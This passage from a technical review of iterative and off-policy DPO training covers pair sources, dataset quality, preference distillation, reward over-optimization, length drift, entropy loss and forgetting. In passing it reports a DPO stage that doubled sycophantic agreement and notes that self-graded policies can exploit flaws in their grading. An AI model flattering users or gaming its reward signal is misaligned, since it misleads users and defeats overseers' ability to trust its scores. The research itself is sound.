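Suppose the student's cosine is 0.8 and the teachers' are 0.5 and 0.3, which correspond to accuracies of 80%, 67% and 60%. The signal is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. If the errors are unrelated, κ equals 0.072 and the student improves, even though both teachers are less accurate. But if the better teacher's error has a cosine of 0.2 with the student's error, and the worse teacher's error is unrelated to the student's, the second term is 0.083 and training initially makes the student worse. Random errors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the theorem holds for most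 teachers, but language models trained on similar text may share more of their errors.

### Olmo 3 and the sources of its pairs

The Allen Institute for AI, where several members of Geng's team work, adopted delta learning for Olmo 3, its open model family of late 2025. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the DPO data as 125,000 pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-0.6B, another 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Qwen3-32B is several times the size of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, so the chosen responses here are no longer weak.

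The family's reasoning models, called Think, also trained on pairs with a strong contrast, followed by online reinforcement learning with an extension of GRPO. For the 32-billion-parameter version, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 66.2% to 70.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 72.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, DPO raised the score from 75.8% to 81.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.5%. DPO lowered the IFEval score from 83.9% to 80.6%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0%. *Olmo 3* also reports that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. The recipe uses other models' responses first and the policy's own later, the same order that worked best for Zephyr.

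In the 7-billion-parameter model, the off-policy DPO stage also more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with what the user says, and reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training only on the delta-learning pairs produced a higher rate than training only on the judged pairs.

### The signature of a fixed pair of models

Pairs from two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how far a stylistic feature gives away the label. If the chosen model uses the feature in a share p_c of its responses and the rejected model in a share p_r, a classifier that sees only this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

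$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the chosen response always comes from a model that uses bullet points in 80% of its responses, and the rejected one from a model that uses them in 30%, then checking a response for bullet points predicts its label correctly 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because they have the same bias. When a judge labels responses from a varied pool of models, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes produces the rejected response. On-policy pairs have an advantage here mainly because both responses come from the same model, rather than because they are fresh. The feature's rates in chosen and rejected responses, p_c and p_r, then differ only if the labeller favours the feature or something correlated with it.

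The experiments kept the prompts of an existing preference dataset but replaced its responses, which had been produced using many models and an AI judge. OLMo2-1B-SFT initially averaged 38.8% on four benchmarks. Training on the original pairs raised this by 4.8 points, whereas pairs that always preferred one model's response over another's lowered it by 0.1 points on average. One of these pairings, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, supplied almost half of Olmo 3's data. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all improved when trained on the original pairs. When trained on Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B, three got worse and the other three stayed level or improved much less.

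This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, and nobody has yet compared the two setups directly. Their students were supervised models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while most of Curci and colleagues' were smaller or had already been through chat training. The heading experiment makes the objection plausible, because DPO there exaggerated a purely stylistic difference more than tenfold. Adding more generators, while still using size as the only label, recovered part of the loss for most models. A varied pool is therefore the safer choice. Curci and colleagues describe a pool ranked by an AI judge as the typical source of DPO data in 2026.

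### Differences between public datasets

"Off-policy data" also covers datasets of very different value. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained the same two supervised models on five public preference datasets with identical settings. These are the averages over 14 benchmarks:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.1 | 56.6 |
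| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

Llama gained 3.9 points from the best dataset but only 1.3 from UltraFeedback, the usual baseline in on-policy experiments. A loop that beats DPO on UltraFeedback might therefore not beat DPO on TuluDPO.

The team also checked the labels with Dong and colleagues' reward model. Its scores matched only 70–80% of the labels in every dataset except the one for code. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes, but filtering helped. UltraMix, a selection from all five datasets based on reward, prompt quality and task type, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and outperformed it on key benchmarks.

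### Distilling the reward model's judgments offline

A group can also keep the old responses and improve the labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, suspected that iterative DPO owes much of its success to its separate preference model. Their method, DP3O, has three steps:

1. Train a preference model on the fixed pairs.
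2. Have it estimate, for each pair, the probability p̂ that the chosen response is better.
3. Train the policy to match a blend of this estimate and the original label.

The loss has the same form as the one Arnesen and colleagues used to train their debaters, without the supervised term. Here the target probability is

$$q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where α is the weight of the original label. Ordinary DPO is the case α = 1. With α = 0.5 and p̂ = 0.7, the target is 0.85, which puts the best margin at 1.73.

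In a controlled test on Anthropic's dialogue data, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model served as both policy and preference model, and a larger reward model stood in for human judgment. Win rates are averages of comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's chosen responses:

| Method | Average win rate (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.55 |
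| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 2.67 |

DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. It took 42% less time than iterative DPO but 68% longer than offline DPO. The paper overstates this result by calling DP3O's performance comparable to that of iterative DPO. Against the dataset's chosen responses alone, DP3O won 53.2% of comparisons and iterative DPO won 61.1%. Compared with DPO, DP3O raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1% to 17.6% on Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% on Llama-3-8B.

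A further experiment separates the effect of the labeller from that of the samples. When the loop used the policy's implicit reward to label its responses, it reached 66.8%, 5.9 points less than with the explicit preference model. When it used DP3O's soft labels, it reached 74.3%, 6.3 points more than DP3O on the fixed pairs. The preference model and the fresh samples therefore contributed about equally.

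### Conditions that favour each source

A model that almost never succeeds can't learn much from its own attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that N samples include a correct solution is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1% and 30 samples, that chance is about 3%, so most such problems yield no usable pair however good the labeller is. A stronger model can supply the missing solution, but only the policy's own samples show which mistakes it currently makes. Using solutions from the dataset did not fix Xu, Fu and colleagues' programming loop, for example.

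Outside responses also have an advantage when the policy's answers to a prompt are nearly alike, because a pool of other models gives the labeller clearer contrasts to judge. Two fixed generators also provide contrast, but with the stylistic bias described above.

On-policy rounds need a more reliable labeller than offline training does. Zhang, Zhou and Cai flipped a share of the original labels, which also made the preference model trained on them less accurate:

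| Flipped labels | Offline DPO (%) | DP3O (%) | Iterative DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

With 45% of the labels flipped, the iterative policy lost to its starting model in 83% of comparisons, while offline DPO performed about as well as the starting model. Choosing the responses with the highest and lowest scores also selects for the preference model's errors, and the loop then trains on those errors.

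The better source of responses can change after the first round, so the choice depends on the number of rounds. A group with a weak supervised model and time for one round should probably use a good public dataset. With time for two, it can use the dataset first and the policy's own samples second. Zephyr reached 33.3% this way, compared with 19.2% when both rounds used its own samples. A model that has already had strong preference training, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, can start with its own samples. Starting with an existing dataset also saves money, because a round without generation or scoring takes 3.8 H100-hours instead of 12.9 in the earlier cost example.

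## What goes wrong as the rounds repeat

Later rounds of iterative DPO train on fresher responses, but they also repeat the labeller's mistakes on a policy that has already learned from them. Most of the loops described above stop after two to four rounds. Increasing answer length is the easiest problem to measure, but the policy can also lose quality, variety and skills that the training was not meant to change. A policy that grades itself can also learn to exploit flaws in its own grading.

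### Longer answers

Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.2 with response length, so that length accounts for 4% of the variation in scores. Suppose also that the policy's answers to a prompt average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 120, and that both lengths and scores are normally distributed. The best of eight responses then scores about 1.42 standard deviations above the average, and the worst scores the same distance below it. On average, the chosen response is 2 × 1.42 × 0.2 × 120 = 68 tokens longer than the rejected one. If the same reward model labelled two random responses instead, the average difference would be 27 tokens.

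If each round of DPO raises the average response length only to that of the chosen responses, and the spread of lengths grows in proportion to the average, answers get 8.5% longer each round, reaching about 510 tokens after three rounds and 910 after ten. But DPO can go far beyond the chosen responses, as it did in Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings, so real growth can be much faster.

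Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much longer answers became when they trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first round trained on existing responses. In the next two, the policy generated two responses to each prompt and a reward model, Starling-RM-34B, picked the better one. After three rounds of plain iterative DPO, answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 5,600 characters, about four times the starting model's 1,376.

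Their repair adds the difference in length to the DPO margin:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}+\alpha\big(|y_c|-|y_r|\big)\right)$$

This is equivalent to ordinary DPO with a reward of r − α|y|, so each token lowers the reward by α. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had derived a regularized loss of this kind for fixed datasets. With α = 0.02, the value Liu, Zhou and colleagues used from the second round on, a pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

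| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| DPO on the first round's pairs | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| With length penalty, three rounds | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The penalty kept answers at about 2,000 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate by 5 points. The later rounds produced a large gain on AlpacaEval 2 but no gain on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, where neither three-round model beat the one trained only on the first round's pairs.

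*AIPO* also found that training on the policy's own responses makes its answers longer. With the same prompts and labeller, a round of DPO produced answers of about 1,620 characters when it used UltraFeedback's responses and 2,200 when it used the policy's own. Further rounds made the answers longer still. SimPO, whose reward is an average per token, led to even longer answers than the other losses over several rounds, so dividing by length was not enough to prevent the growth.

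The loss in *AIPO* gives more weight to pairs in which the reference model already assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Longer responses usually have lower log probabilities, so pairs with a longer chosen response tend to get less weight, much as they do with an explicit length penalty. The full method, which also includes Pang and colleagues' likelihood term, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 46.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with answers of about 1,980 characters.

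Lanchantin and colleagues kept the loss unchanged and chose the checkpoint with the highest length-normalized reward on held-out prompts. This takes almost no extra work, but is limited to the policies that training produces.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Reward models can overrate features other than length. In the usual course of over-optimization, as described in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score that model gives, but true quality improves only for a while and then often declines. The reward model learned from responses that earlier models wrote. As the policy's responses become less like those, the reward model has to score unfamiliar text, and training reinforces whatever it overrates. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues,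 2025) concludes that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format changes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimized against those, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows a simple formula:

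$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the derivative is zero, and falls to zero at e times that distance. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, a policy whose gain peaks at a KL divergence of 10 has lost all of it at about 74.

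DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven strengths of KL penalty (β), and GPT-4 judged the summaries they produced. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of a pass over the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest hardly got worse with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape is uncertain.

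A length penalty did not stop the decline, although length mattered more for smaller models, whose implicit rewards followed it more closely. *AIPO* likewise found that stronger base models generally had less trouble with length, so groups that can afford only small models are at a disadvantage.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied single offline runs, but each round of iterative DPO is also a short offline run, because the policy trains on a fixed batch. Over-optimization can therefore start within a round even if the labels are good. Validating during the round takes little compute and helps guard against this, since the best checkpoint may come well before the end of the batch. Training loss is a poor substitute for validation because, in their experiments, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at classifying pairs was strongly related to the quality of its answers.

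### Retraining the reward model

New labels on the latest policy's responses can bring the reward model up to date. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds of PPO, using a policy with 410 million parameters and a main reward model with 70 million. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs in place of humans, and the team trained a new reward model before running PPO again.

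Retraining clearly reduced over-optimization. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances when each round restarted from the supervised model. Training the reward model on the pairs from all rounds helped more than using only the newest pairs or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models brought no clear gain over using only the newest model, although combining scores worked much better with reward models of 160 million parameters. Improvements flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

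Results also depended on where the policy started each round. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Policies that started from a blend of old and new weights improved steadily, but the worst runs still did not recover.

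Dong and colleagues saw no loss when they started each round of iterative DPO from the previous round's weights. This may not conflict with Wolf and colleagues' result, because Wolf and colleagues set the KL penalty at only 0.0001 and let their policies move very far. Continuing from the latest weights saves computation in a short loop, but a group whose model has started to deteriorate should return to an earlier checkpoint, since another round may not repair it.

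Most of the loops in the earlier sections keep the reward model frozen. Retraining it on its own labels would add no information about what people prefer, so improving it requires new judgments from people or a stronger model, an expense the loops were meant to avoid.

### Loss of variety

A policy also becomes more predictable as it trains. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

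$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, average entropy fell substantially with semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, even though response length stayed stable. Measured entropy did not fall with offline DPO, but the team measured it on the training responses, which the starting model had written in that run, so the trained policy may have lost variety without the measurement showing it. Entropy fell less in chat, perhaps because the reward model gives graded scores and the answers improve gradually.

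The team tried adding an entropy bonus to the DPO loss at four strengths from 0.0001 to 0.0005. They could not reliably keep entropy stable throughout training and left the problem to future work.

When a policy's samples vary less, they yield fewer useful preference pairs. If a policy has a 50% chance of solving each mathematics problem, eight samples will include both a right and a wrong answer 99% of the time. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has the same accuracy but yields no pairs. Training pushes a policy from the first state towards the second, which helps to explain why Pang and colleagues had fewer pairs each round.

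A reward model can always supply preference pairs, but their labels become less reliable over the rounds. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then ranks two random responses correctly 75% of the time. If the policy's responses become more alike and the spread in quality halves, while the errors stay as large, accuracy falls to 65%. The average difference in true quality between the best- and worst-scoring of eight responses falls from 2.0 to 0.64. The policy therefore learns less about true quality from each pair and fits the reward model's errors more.

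*AIPO* provides some evidence for this mechanism. The two responses in a pair scored 0.86 for similarity when Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote both and 0.64 when they came from UltraFeedback. The paper argues that similar responses are harder to rank and that forcing the policy to separate them contributes to long, uninformative answers. But these scores compare two sources of data, not successive rounds. None of these studies measured how much of the usual plateau comes from lost variety and how much from reused prompts or a frozen labeller.

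Sampling at a higher temperature, which Pang and colleagues tried, can restore some variety. New prompts can also help, as can responses from other models, though those responses bring back the mismatch that on-policy sampling was meant to remove.

### Collapsing lengths and sudden divergence

In mathematics, answers can become too short instead of too long. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO with a fixed reference model, response length collapsed and accuracy on validation problems fell. Faster training increased the risk. At the start, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, so chosen responses tended to be short. This correlation had the same effect as a labeller biased towards short answers, even though the answer check did not reward brevity.

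Updating the reference model along with the generator prevented the collapse, and answers then grew gradually longer. This is surprising, because a fixed reference is supposed to keep the policy close to its starting point. The DPO weights may explain it. When the reference equals the current policy, every pair starts with a weight of one half. With a fixed reference, changes from earlier steps remain in the log ratios and add up over the tokens in a response, so pairs can start with weights close to zero or one. The team did not test this explanation, and their chat runs kept a fixed reference without this kind of collapse.

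A larger epsilon in the Adam optimizer made sudden divergence less likely, and Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the usual value gives near-zero gradients too much influence. Adam divides the running average of each gradient by a measure of its recent size:

$$\text{step}=\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate, m the average gradient, v the average squared gradient and ε a small constant. If a parameter's gradient has shrunk to a steady 10⁻⁶, Adam still takes 99% of a full step with ε = 10⁻⁸, but only about 1% with ε = 10⁻⁴. At the larger ε, a steady gradient of 10⁻³ still produces 91% of a full step. The larger ε therefore prevents near-zero, mostly noisy gradients from moving the model as much as useful ones.

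The team used 10⁻⁴ for mathematics. This value also slows training, but a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping can offset the slowdown. For the chat runs, the team kept 10⁻⁸ but clipped gradients ten times more tightly.

### Problems that PPO and GRPO share

Switching to online reinforcement learning would not remove most of these problems. Entropy fell with GRPO as well as DPO, and Gao and colleagues first measured over-optimization with reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. PPO and GRPO also raise the probability of long answers if the reward model scores them too highly. GRPO's usual length normalization, which Lanchantin and colleagues left out, may instead favour short answers because it shrinks the gradients from long ones.

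Other problems come from the DPO loss or from working in rounds. If probability drifts to unlabelled responses, nothing corrects it until the next round, whereas an online method would sample those responses within a few updates. Training on best-versus-worst pairs also exaggerates any feature the reward model overrates. One practical advantage of separate rounds is that a group can read the new responses and check their lengths before training on them.

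### Lost skills

Chat training can damage skills that its prompts and rewards do not cover. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0% and on AMC23 from 23.7% to 15.0%. By contrast, training only on mathematics raised chat scores from 32.0% to 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 27.8% to 34.9% on Arena-Hard. The length-regularized loop also reduced accuracy on the GSM8K math benchmark, from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third.

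These losses seem at odds with *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), which showed that on-policy training protects existing skills. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on other tasks. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from either a 70-billion-parameter model or the starting model. GRPO achieved similar or better results on the target task in most cases, with little loss elsewhere, while both kinds of supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also kept the model from reaching the same accuracy on the target task, even with more passes over the data.

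Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage mainly to on-policy data rather than to its KL penalty. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Fine-tuning on answers generated once by the starting model was not enough, but generating new answers at the start of each pass greatly reduced forgetting. That schedule closely resembles iterative DPO, although the experiment used a supervised loss.

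Their explanation adds to the earlier account of mode-seeking by showing that how much a policy forgets depends on the shape of its distribution. In a simulation with a single bell curve, the mode-seeking objective forgot more than the mode-covering objective of supervised fine-tuning. When the policy had learned 90% of the new target, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one under the mode-seeking objective and 0.64 under the mode-covering objective. With two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, the mode-seeking objective moved only the second curve and left the first nearly intact. The mode-covering objective took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model with many skills probably resembles the second case more, but two curves are a very simple stand-in for a language model.

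*RL's Razor* (2025) also found that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. It attributes the difference to KL divergence from the starting model, which predicted forgetting for both methods when measured on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning on data distilled from the reinforcement-learning policy gave the same trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting as reinforcement learning, so the resulting distribution mattered more than the algorithm.

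*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) later found a moderate correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one training task, KUP. On another, the biomedical question set BioASQ, larger divergence often went with less forgetting. Each correlation rests on only six runs, too few to be conclusive.

If distance does matter, it could explain why the chat results differ from the studies of forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues rewarded answers as simply right or wrong, which puts little pressure on a policy that already answers correctly to keep changing. A reward model for chat can keep giving higher scores to longer or more elaborate answers, and the low β in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs did little to limit how far the policy moved. Fresh samples would then favour nearby solutions at each step without limiting the total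 distance over many steps. Mixing mathematics problems into the chat training did prevent the loss, because it rewarded the skill directly.
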